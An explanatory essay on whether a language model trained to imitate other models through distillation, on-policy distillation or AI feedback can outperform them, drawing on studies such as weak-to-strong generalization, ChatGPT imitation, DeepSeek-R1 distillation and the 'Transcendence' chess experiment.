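# Can a Language Model Trained to Imitate Other Language Models Outperform Them?

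## The question and what counts as outperforming a supervisor

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers now routinely train new language models on other models' written answers, probabilities for the next word, or judgements of which answer is better. The model that supplies this material is the supervisor, or teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reports in *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) that NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers for its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

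In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) ask, "can an LLM that aligns with other LLMs outperform those LLMs?" (LLM stands for large language model.) They first answer that it probably can't, because a student model that merely imitates other models, with only limited supervision, would struggle to learn the finer points of their behavior. But they add that the approach can still work because large models generalize well, meaning that they handle cases their training examples did not cover.

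The passage is a few sentences long, and its evidence is thin. It is part of a discussion of reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model towards higher-scoring ones. Xiao and Zhu point to the strong results that people have had using ready-made language models as reward models, and they cite RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark by Lambert and colleagues. But RewardBench measures how well the reward models themselves tell better answers from worse ones, so a high score doesn't show whether any student outperformed its supervisor. The pessimistic answer is also weaker than it could be, because the reason given for it is that a student with little data would fall short, which doesn't rule out a student with plenty of data outperforming its supervisor.

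### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this list of probabilities is its next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a decent model might put 0.95 on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program writes by picking a token from the distribution, adding it to the text and computing the next distribution. Every answer is produced this way, so teaching a model anything means changing these probabilities.

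Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Developers run the model over huge amounts of text and, at each position, adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose, such as instructions paired with good responses. The size of this set varies widely. Xiao and Zhu mention one with 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks, and another with just 1,000 examples that was enough to make a 65-billion-parameter model competitive with models that had far more fine-tuning.

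Supervision by another model usually comes at this later stage. By then the student has trained on a vast body of text, much of it written by people more expert than the supervisor, so it is never purely an imitator of its supervisor.

### Four ways for one model to train another

The simplest way to imitate a supervisor is to copy its written answers. The supervisor writes a response to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes the student on these responses as if they were right. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the total log-probability the student gives to them. *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that each token influences the student's update in proportion to how unlikely the student rated it. A response can be as short as "true" or "false", which is useful for experiments because such labels are easy to mark.

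Matching probabilities gives the student more information from each answer than copying text does. If the supervisor assigns 0.6 to one token and 0.4 to another, a student that matches probabilities is trained on both numbers, while a student that copies text is trained only on the token that was sampled. With enough sampled answers the difference disappears, because the samples on average reproduce the distribution they came from. Thinking Machines treats the two methods as having the same objective, and both are commonly called "distillation".

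Both train the student only on text that the supervisor wrote. When the student writes its own text, it makes mistakes that the supervisor never makes, reaches contexts that no training example covered, and drifts further off with each step. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it wrote itself. The supervisor computes the probability it would have given to each token of that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

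One worked example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, with 235 billion, heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. So a token's grade measures how likely the teacher was to produce it at that point, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct.

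Finally, the supervisor can score or rank answers without writing any itself. When a language model does this in place of people, the result is called AI feedback. Often, a reward model turns these preferences into scores, so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a large difference means near certainty. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then makes the student more likely to produce the answers that scored well. The student gets only one number for a whole answer, whereas a distilling teacher gives feedback on every token, but that number doesn't train the student to write what the supervisor would have written. Xiao and Zhu ask their question about this kind of supervision, although their doubt, that the student is "merely imitating", fits the other methods better.

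### KL divergence and its two directions

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the supervisor's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every token x. In words: draw tokens from P, note each time how much more probable the token is under P than under Q (on a logarithmic scale), and take the average. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on which distribution comes first.

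Forward KL, which puts the supervisor first and is the form of Xiao and Zhu's distillation loss, averages over tokens to which the supervisor gives high probability. The loss is large if the student gives any of them very low probability, so the student learns to cover them all. Reverse KL, which puts the student first and is what Thinking Machines uses for on-policy distillation, averages over tokens that the student produces. The loss is then large if the student produces tokens that the supervisor would hardly ever use, but dropping some of the supervisor's options adds little to it. Thinking Machines calls this "mode seeking", meaning that the student concentrates its probability on one behaviour instead of spreading it over several.

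An invented example shows how much the order matters. After the text "For lunch she had", the supervisor gives 0.495 to "soup", 0.495 to "salad" and 0.01 to "gravel". One student gives 0.98 to "soup" and 0.01 to each of the others, while a second gives each word a third. With the supervisor first, the divergence is 1.59 for the first student and 0.36 for the second (in natural logarithms), so training would favour the second, even though it gives "gravel" a probability of one third. With the student first, the figures are 0.63 and 0.91, so training would favour the student that prefers "soup".

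Software often widens the difference between the two directions by comparing only the few most likely tokens. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* points out that the forward direction uses the teacher's most likely tokens and the reverse direction uses the student's. As a result, the same two models give different losses on the same text. According to Thinking Machines, fine-tuning on the teacher's text can also teach a student tokens it would never have produced, while the reverse direction selects among outputs the student can already produce.

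In both directions, the divergence is zero only when the student matches its supervisor exactly, and the two then get the same score under the same settings. A student that scores higher under those settings must therefore differ from its supervisor somewhere.

### Better than what?

If three supervisors score 50%, 60% and 70% on a test, a student that scores 65% beats the average supervisor but not the best one. Anyone who had these models could use the best supervisor instead, so beating the average has little practical value. "The average" can mean the mean of the supervisors' scores, as it does here, or the score they get when their answers are combined, for example by majority vote. The combined answers sometimes score higher than each individual supervisor.

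Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a simplified linear student measured by squared error, beating the supervisors' combined output, beating the best single supervisor and matching a student trained on correct labels do not imply one another. In one of their examples, two supervisors have errors of 8 and 2, and their students have errors of 2 and 4 respectively. The students' average error is 3, compared with 5 for the supervisors. But the better supervisor's student has twice its supervisor's error, and neither student has a lower error than the better supervisor.

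A student can also improve on the score it had before training, and reports of distillation often lead with this gain. In the Qwen3 Technical Report, on-policy distillation raised a student's score on AIME'24, a set of mathematics problems, from 55.0% to 74.4%. The gain is large, but it doesn't show whether the student outperformed its teacher.

The last comparison is with the strong ceiling, the score that the same student would reach if it were trained on correct labels instead of the supervisor's. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where models at the level of GPT-2 supervised the far more capable GPT-4. They describe the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows." It is a reference point rather than a hard limit, since a student can score above it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a training method, ANCHOR,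 whose weakly supervised reward models scored on average 0.11 points above the models trained on correct labels, a negligible margin. On unfamiliar kinds of data, the same method scored 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels for that data.

For Xiao and Zhu's question, a student outperforms its supervisors only if it scores higher than the best of them. Whether the supervision caused that result is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the student could do before it was trained to imitate them.

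### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues fold three of these scores into one fraction, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the trained student 75% and the strong ceiling is 80%, the student has covered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student matched its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the student does worse than its supervisor, PGR is negative. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) leaves negative values as they are, while Xiao and Zhu raise them to zero, which makes a student that did worse than its supervisor look the same as one that matched it. PGR only makes sense when the ceiling is above the supervisor. In ordinary distillation, with a large teacher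 and a small student, the ceiling may well be below it.

If the student already scored 72% before any training, PGR is still 0.75, because the formula doesn't include the student's starting score. But the student was then already 12 points ahead of its supervisor, out of a final lead of 15. At most 3 points of improvement came from the supervisor, out of the 8 that separated the untrained student from the ceiling. If the untrained student had scored 78%, training would have lowered its score by 3 points, and PGR would still be 0.75.

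Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the students' scores before training. Across 180 training runs (12 pairs of models on 15 datasets), the students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors and 86.3% for the ceiling. The students began below their supervisors and ended above them, so ability they had already shown before training cannot explain the result. The averages give a PGR of 0.46. The students gained 7.4 points, about two thirds of the 11.2 points between their starting score and the ceiling. Goel and colleagues also estimate a higher ceiling of 89.2%, for a student that would get right everything its supervisor did as well as everything it could get right itself. Against that ceiling, PGR drops to 0.33.

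The starting score also depends on the prompt. Burns and colleagues tested models on seven language tasks using only prompts, without fine-tuning. Most did poorly, but the largest, given five worked examples in the prompt, became competitive with fine-tuned models on many of the tasks. The student that scored 72% might score only 60% with a worse prompt. The supervisor would then seem to have added 15 points, though a better prompt alone would have added 12 of them.

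Someone who has a few correct labels could fine-tune the strong model on them directly instead of using a supervisor. To test whether the supervisor was worth using, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong et al., 2025) reports a second measure alongside PGR, called the outperforming ratio. This is the excess error of a strong model trained on the available correct labels, divided by the excess error of the student trained by the supervisor. If the ratio is below 1, training on the correct labels would have produced a better model with less work, even if the student far outperformed its supervisor.

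## The case that imitation limits the student

Xiao and Zhu doubt that an imitator can outperform its supervisors because it gets too little supervision. A stronger argument gives the student unlimited supervision and still concludes that it can't get ahead. The argument rests on the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. When a student learns from a supervisor's answers or probabilities, the loss is usually the cross-entropy:

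H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) · log Q(x),

where P is the supervisor's next-token distribution, Q is the student's, and the sum runs over every token x. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

The first part, H(P) = −Σ P(x) · log P(x), depends only on the supervisor, so training can reduce only the KL divergence. That can't go below zero. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. Putting Q(x)/P(x) in place of t gives

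−KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( Q(x) / P(x) ) ≤ Σ ( Q(x) − P(x) ) = 0,

because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is therefore zero only if Q equals P for every token, and the student with the lowest possible loss is an exact copy of its supervisor.

Suppose a supervisor answers a true-or-false question correctly 70% of the time. A student that copies it has a cross-entropy of 0.61 (in natural logarithms) against the supervisor's answers. A student that answers correctly 95% of the time has a higher cross-entropy, 0.93, so training would push it back towards 70%. This happens because the loss measures agreement with the supervisor rather than correctness, so it penalizes the student for knowing more.

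A student that matches its supervisor's probabilities at every token also matches them on whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The student therefore has the same expected score as its supervisor on any test.

The argument needs four assumptions. The student must have unlimited data covering every kind of text it will be tested on. It must have enough capacity, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the supervisor's distribution. Training must find that setting. Finally, the student must sample its answers from the probabilities it has learned. If it always picked the most likely answer, the student that gets its question right 70% of the time would get it right every time, but so would the supervisor under the same rule. A student with several supervisors copies their average, which can't beat the best of them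 without such a change in sampling.

The argument also assumes that the supervisor is the only source of the training signal. Developers can mix in ordinary training on human text, which teaches the student to imitate that text as well. The argument doesn't apply to AI feedback, because it doesn't train the student to copy.

### What happens as the copy improves

These conditions are easiest to meet with very small networks. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a small image-recognition network on only 200 pictures of handwritten digits, and it reached about 85% accuracy. They then used this network as the teacher for an identical one, which learned from more than 750,000 pictures in the largest run, all labeled with the teacher's predictions. With enough pictures, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of the test images,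 but it scored no higher.

In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, a larger network on a harder set of images did beat its teacher, as long as the distillation set was small. When they added more images, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. They describe the student's lead as "only possible by virtue of failing at the distillation procedure". Lack of capacity can't explain the failure, because student and teacher had the same design. One cause was that training didn't get the student to match its teacher, even on the images it had trained on.

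Closer imitation doesn't always make the student less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, together more accurate than a single network, the student's accuracy rose slightly as it agreed with them more. In other cases, agreement and accuracy are unrelated. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) reports that across four pairs of image networks, students agreed with their teachers about equally often, although only some students gained accuracy from distillation.

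Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the corresponding experiment on language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students started from scratch and learned only from their teachers' probabilities, on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Some students larger than their teacher came to predict new text better than it did, but with enough tokens their loss on new text rose again until it matched the teacher's.

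Busbridge and colleagues explain the student's return to the teacher's level as the formal argument does. The larger student can represent whatever the smaller teacher does, and enough of the teacher's output eventually determines the student's behaviour everywhere. They don't claim to explain why the student first got ahead. The return is the best evidence that the limit is real for language models, but these students had no other source of knowledge, whereas a pretrained student starts with a great deal.

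### Learning from limited feedback

Most fine-tuning stops long before the student becomes a perfect copy, so the pessimistic case needs a second argument for students trained on only some of their supervisor's behaviour. Xiao and Zhu call a model "underdetermined" when several different sets of parameters achieve the same objective. Many different students could reproduce 100,000 of a supervisor's answers perfectly and still answer the next question differently. What the 100,000 answers have in common largely determines which of these students training produces.

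A supervisor model's answers mostly have style in common. Suppose the supervisor opens every answer with a short summary and states a particular fact in one answer out of a million. A student trained on 100,000 answers gets 100,000 examples of the opening summary, but has about a 90% chance of getting no examples of the fact. If the fact does appear, it takes up a few tokens among millions, so learning it barely lowers the loss. Skills fall between style and rare facts. The training data may include plenty of correct sums, but several wrong methods can also give the right results on those particular sums.

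Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its text doesn't remove the problem. Busbridge and colleagues compared 198-million-parameter students with their teachers and found that the two matched where the student was confident, but that students of larger teachers gave their less confident predictions too little probability. The researchers take this as a sign that the students had not properly learned the less likely outcomes.

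If this argument is right, a student trained on a modest number of answers should sound like its supervisor and know less.

### The imitators of ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Much of that output came from conversations users had shared online.

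On tests of exam knowledge, factual question answering and programming, the students did no better than the same models before imitation, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help. Yet when about 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, they rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. The workers had mostly responded to style, which can hide factual errors from people without the time or expertise to check.

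The student closely copied ChatGPT's style. Before training, the LLaMA models, including the 13-billion-parameter model and its smaller version, used a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT used one. After training on 150 million tokens, the figure was 81%. When Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a second answer to the same prompts, it used a list in 83% of those cases, so the student had little room left to improve on this measure.

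Knowledge was another matter, as the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, show:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on about 6,000 relevant examples closed 7 points of the larger student's 11-point gap with ChatGPT, while training on a much larger set of general conversations lowered its score. Some of this difference may come from the format of the answers, because the test counts only exact matches, which favours students trained on short answers over those trained to chat. Even so, the result suggests that the general conversations failed because they rarely covered the material on the test, not because imitation can transfer only style.

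A larger base model, the pretrained model that the student starts from, did raise scores steadily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. They also wrote that imitators are "roughly upper-bounded by the capabilities of the target proprietary model". Their experiments didn't test that bound, because every student started from a base model weaker than ChatGPT. The larger student trained on similar factual questions closed most of the gap on Natural Questions but still scored 4 points below ChatGPT.

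In the same month, *LIMA* (2023) proposed a general version of the idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning models on growing numbers of examples. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to 7,500 examples in mathematics and 2,700 in multi-step questions.

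The kind of example also mattered. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on *LIMA*'s 1,000 general examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. So the limited-feedback argument is right that the student learns style before skills, but it gives no reason to think that the student never learns the skills.

### Training a model on its own answers

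When a model learns from its own answers, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so the divergence between them is already zero and the formal argument predicts no improvement. Training on an answer raises its probability and, because probabilities must add up to 1, lowers the probability of others. Averaged over many answers drawn from the model, these updates cancel out. With a finite sample they don't cancel exactly, and the model drifts towards the answers it happened to produce.

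Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 became much better at programming when they trained on the output of a larger model. But in early experiments, training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output did not help and could even make it worse. *Regurgitative Training* (2024) uses translation experiments to offer two reasons why model-written text is worse training material than real data: it contains more errors, and it is probably less varied.

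Meta got around the problem by running the code. Llama 3 wrote solutions to a wide range of programming problems, along with tests for them, and ordinary software checked the solutions and ran the tests. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. The training set included only dialogues that passed every check, about a million in all. The results of running the code came from outside the model, so this was no longer pure imitation.

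None of these experiments tests a student that is stronger than its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues' students started out much weaker than ChatGPT, and the largest Llama 3 model was its own teacher, so the two were equally strong. A weak student may fail to catch up because of its own limited abilities, in which case the result is little evidence about the limits of imitation. The improvement from larger base models is some evidence for this explanation. Busbridge and colleagues did use students larger than their teachers, but those students had not first learned from human text.

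### What distilled reasoning models changed

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. A student trained on this working sees the method as well as the result, which is much more informative than the answer alone. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes fine-tuning six smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. Their scores, in per cent, include mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

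| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, a far more general model, at mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the view that imitation passes on only style. But the same student was well behind GPT-4o in science and programming.

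DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, far below the 72.6% scored by the student of the same size distilled from a stronger teacher.

All six students nevertheless scored below R1 on all four tests. The closest any of them came was on AIME 2024 with majority voting, in which a model answers each problem many times and its most common answer counts. The 70-billion-parameter student got 26 of the 30 problems right (86.7%), the same score DeepSeek reports for R1 with majority voting.

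Newer teachers have produced larger gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.76% on GSM8K to between 52% and 55% after training on step-by-step working from three commercial models. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.43%. Those pairs also show the student the answer format, so learning the format can't account for most of the gain. The working added less on MATH, a harder set of problems, where the student reached 12% to 16% with it and 11% with questions and answers alone.

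The older complaint about style still partly applies. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) finds that distilled students write at the same length as their teachers but apply the long method mechanically, even where a simpler one would do. This finding concerns the effort students spend on a problem, and they can waste effort and still get the answer right.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) argues most directly for a limit, stating that a student "inherits its teacher's ceiling". In its experiments, models with fewer than a billion parameters learned to write summaries from one of two teachers of equal size. The teacher that reasoned before writing scored 88.6 on a checklist, and its student scored 75.1. The other teacher scored 68.8, and its student scored 56.9, which was no real improvement over the untrained model. The better teacher produced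 the better student, but both students scored about 12 to 14 points below their teachers, so neither came close to the supposed ceiling.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. The reasoning of a very strong model was often a poor match for a much weaker student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) advises developers to check that distillation improves on the student's original score before preferring the stronger teacher. Students this far below their teachers are limited by how much of the teacher's reasoning they can learn to use.

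## The case that the student averages out its supervisors' mistakes

The formal argument for a limit assumes that the student samples its answers from the probabilities it has learned. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the student favours its most likely answers instead. If its supervisors make different mistakes, they agree on the right answer more often than on any particular wrong one, so the answer with the most combined support can be right more often than any single supervisor.

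Zhang and colleagues call the sources of the training data "experts". In their main experiment these are human chess players, but the mathematics is the same for supervisor models. Expert i gives a probability fᵢ(y|x) to each answer y to a question x, and R(f) is the average reward that f's answers earn on a test, for example 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A student f̂ achieves "transcendence" if

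R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

so it has to beat the best expert.

### From an average to a vote

In the simplest version, one expert, picked at random, answers each question. Under the assumptions of the cross-entropy argument, the student learns the plain average of the experts' probabilities. According to Proposition 1, a student that samples from this average never beats the best expert. Expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities of k experts also averages their rewards:

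R(f̂) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

Lowering the sampling temperature, τ, can let the student beat its experts. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5, a split of 80% to 20% becomes 94% to 6%, and near zero the model almost always gives its most likely answer. By Proposition 2, the student beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, it would do so by always giving its most likely answer. As the temperature falls, the student's reward approaches the reward for always giving that answer, so if that reward is higher than every expert's, the student's is too once the temperature is low enough. The proposition doesn't guarantee that always giving the most likely answer beats every expert.

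Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases where a student can outperform the experts it imitates. In Proposition 3, a single expert knows every right answer but sometimes picks at random from all the options. The random picks add the same probability to every option, so the right answer stays the most likely unless the expert always picks at random. In Proposition 4, each expert knows one subject perfectly and guesses at random in the others. Suppose there are ten such experts, one for each of ten equally common subjects, and four options per question. Each expert scores 32.5%. On every question, the experts' average probability is 0.325 for the right answer and 0.225 for each wrong one, so a student that learns this average and always gives its most likely answer scores 100%.

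Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, although it averages the experts' probabilities rather than counting their first choices. Suppose one expert gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.55 and the right answer 0.45, and a second expert does the same with a different wrong answer. Both prefer a wrong answer, but their average gives 0.45 to the right answer and only 0.275 to each wrong one.

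### Random errors and settled errors

The guesses in Propositions 3 and 4 favour no particular wrong answer, whereas real supervisors often prefer one. Take a supervisor that answers questions with two options. On 70% of them it picks the right answer 80% of the time, and on the other 30% it does so only 20% of the time. Its score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. A student that has learned its probabilities exactly would score as follows:

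| How the student answers | First 70% of questions | Other 30% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from what it learned | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Samples at a temperature of 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 68% |
| Always gives its likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The student no longer makes random errors on the first group, which raises its score by 14 points. On the second group, the supervisor prefers the wrong answer, so the student gets every question wrong, which lowers its score by 6 points. If the supervisor preferred the wrong answer on more than half of the questions, always giving the most likely answer would lower the overall score.

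More answers from the same supervisor can't raise the student's score above 70%, but answers from other supervisors might. Suppose three supervisors each have this profile but make their settled errors on different questions. The average probability of the right answer is then at least 0.6 on every question, and the student can score 100%. If all three make their settled errors on the same questions, the student still scores 70%.

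If the supervisor in the table is a language model, it can also score 70% by always giving its most likely answer, so much of the gain doesn't require training a student.

A student can average out mistakes across similar questions, even if it sees only one answer to each. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits. They changed many of the labels at random before training and then kept them fixed. The network got 1.01% of the test digits wrong when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even at 80%, pictures of a given digit had the right label 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels only about 9% of the time. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept accuracy above 90% on handwritten digits with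 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one, though that much noise requires a larger training set.

Guan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's accuracy doesn't limit the network "provided the teacher's errors are random". Their medical data suggest that real experts' errors are only partly random. Two doctors who graded the same eye image for damage from diabetes agreed 55.4% of the time, while a doctor who regraded an image matched their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time. If all the disagreement were random, the two figures should be about the same. The gap suggests that some doctors consistently grade differently from others, and averaging removes those differences only if the doctors don't tend to err in the same direction.

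### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None of the models were given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty, and lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

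At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, above every player they had learned from. They did this only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. The researchers analysed 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and compared its moves at a lower temperature with those it would have made at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensible moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way.

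Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training data were not varied enough. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The data fit this explanation, since players' moves in the same position varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. But this comparison covers only three datasets, and only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The model itself could also be the cause. The two successful models reached about the same level, which may be the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position, and the researchers did not try other sizes.

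Maia, an earlier family of chess networks also trained to predict human moves, shows both effects. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each version plays above the ratings it was trained on. It compares Maia 1100 to "a committee of 1100-rated players", but adds that this version still makes many human-like blunders. According to Maia Chess' *introducing maia*, Maia 1100 predicts the moves of 1100-rated players much better than those of 1900-rated players. Players at the 1100 level must therefore share some mistakes, which a vote among them preserves.

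### Specialists and combined knowledge

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people mostly write about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes three ways a student can outperform its experts. "Skill denoising" is the vote described above. In "skill selection", the student learns each subject mainly from the experts who know it. In "skill generalization", it combines facts that no single expert knows all of.

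Selection can work without a lower temperature. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, so that each scores 70% on an exam divided equally between the two. If they write equally often about both fields, a student that samples from what it learned also scores 70%. If 90% of the text in each field comes from its specialist, the student scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this requires

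E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) ] > 0,

where r_a(x) is the reward expert a earns on question x, g(a|x) is the probability that a wrote the training text on it, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the expert who is better on a question should also tend to be the one who writes about it.

To test the three modes, Abreu and colleagues built a network of about 54,500 facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have learned in pretraining. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs from their own partly false versions of the network. In the denoising test, each expert's version included a random 20% of the true facts. A student GPT-2, fine-tuned on paragraphs from 100 such experts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, students scored close to their experts.

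In the selection test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular topics. With enough experts who mostly kept to their topics, the student's accuracy was nearly perfect. But the setup did not make the non-experts share false beliefs, so some of this gain may come from denoising.

The generalization test asked questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The student had to name the governor of the place where Glimmerhold died. The training data included 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both facts, to show the student how such questions work. The student, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording in the training paragraphs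 raised this to 37%. When the student first wrote down what linked the two facts (here, Galadron Abyss), it got more than 60% right.

Abreu and colleagues explain why a student might learn to combine facts. Memorizing the 80,000 examples takes 80,000 entries, while storing the single facts takes about 54,500, plus a rule for combining them. A student biased toward simple solutions should learn the rule. But the student scored only 34% although it had learned nearly all the single facts, so this bias was weak in practice. Writing out the connecting fact helps because each step then needs only something at least one expert had learned.

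Combining facts is very different from inventing a method. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues describe their own result as "just denoising of errors", with no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Averaging the supervisors' answers won't supply a skill that they all lack and that can't be built from what they do know.

### Students that beat a teacher of the same size

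Researchers had reported students that outperformed their teachers years before this theory. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained image networks on the probabilities produced by a finished network of the same design. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, one teacher had an error rate of 17.69% and its student 16.69%. The student's only labels were the teacher's probabilities. On CIFAR-10, an easier set, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

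The students had hardly any teacher mistakes to average out, because the teachers generally got all of their training pictures right and the students learned from those same pictures. The language-model teachers in the study were not this accurate on their training text, and their students improved only when the training also included the true next words. One student trained this way reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 71.87 to 68.56.

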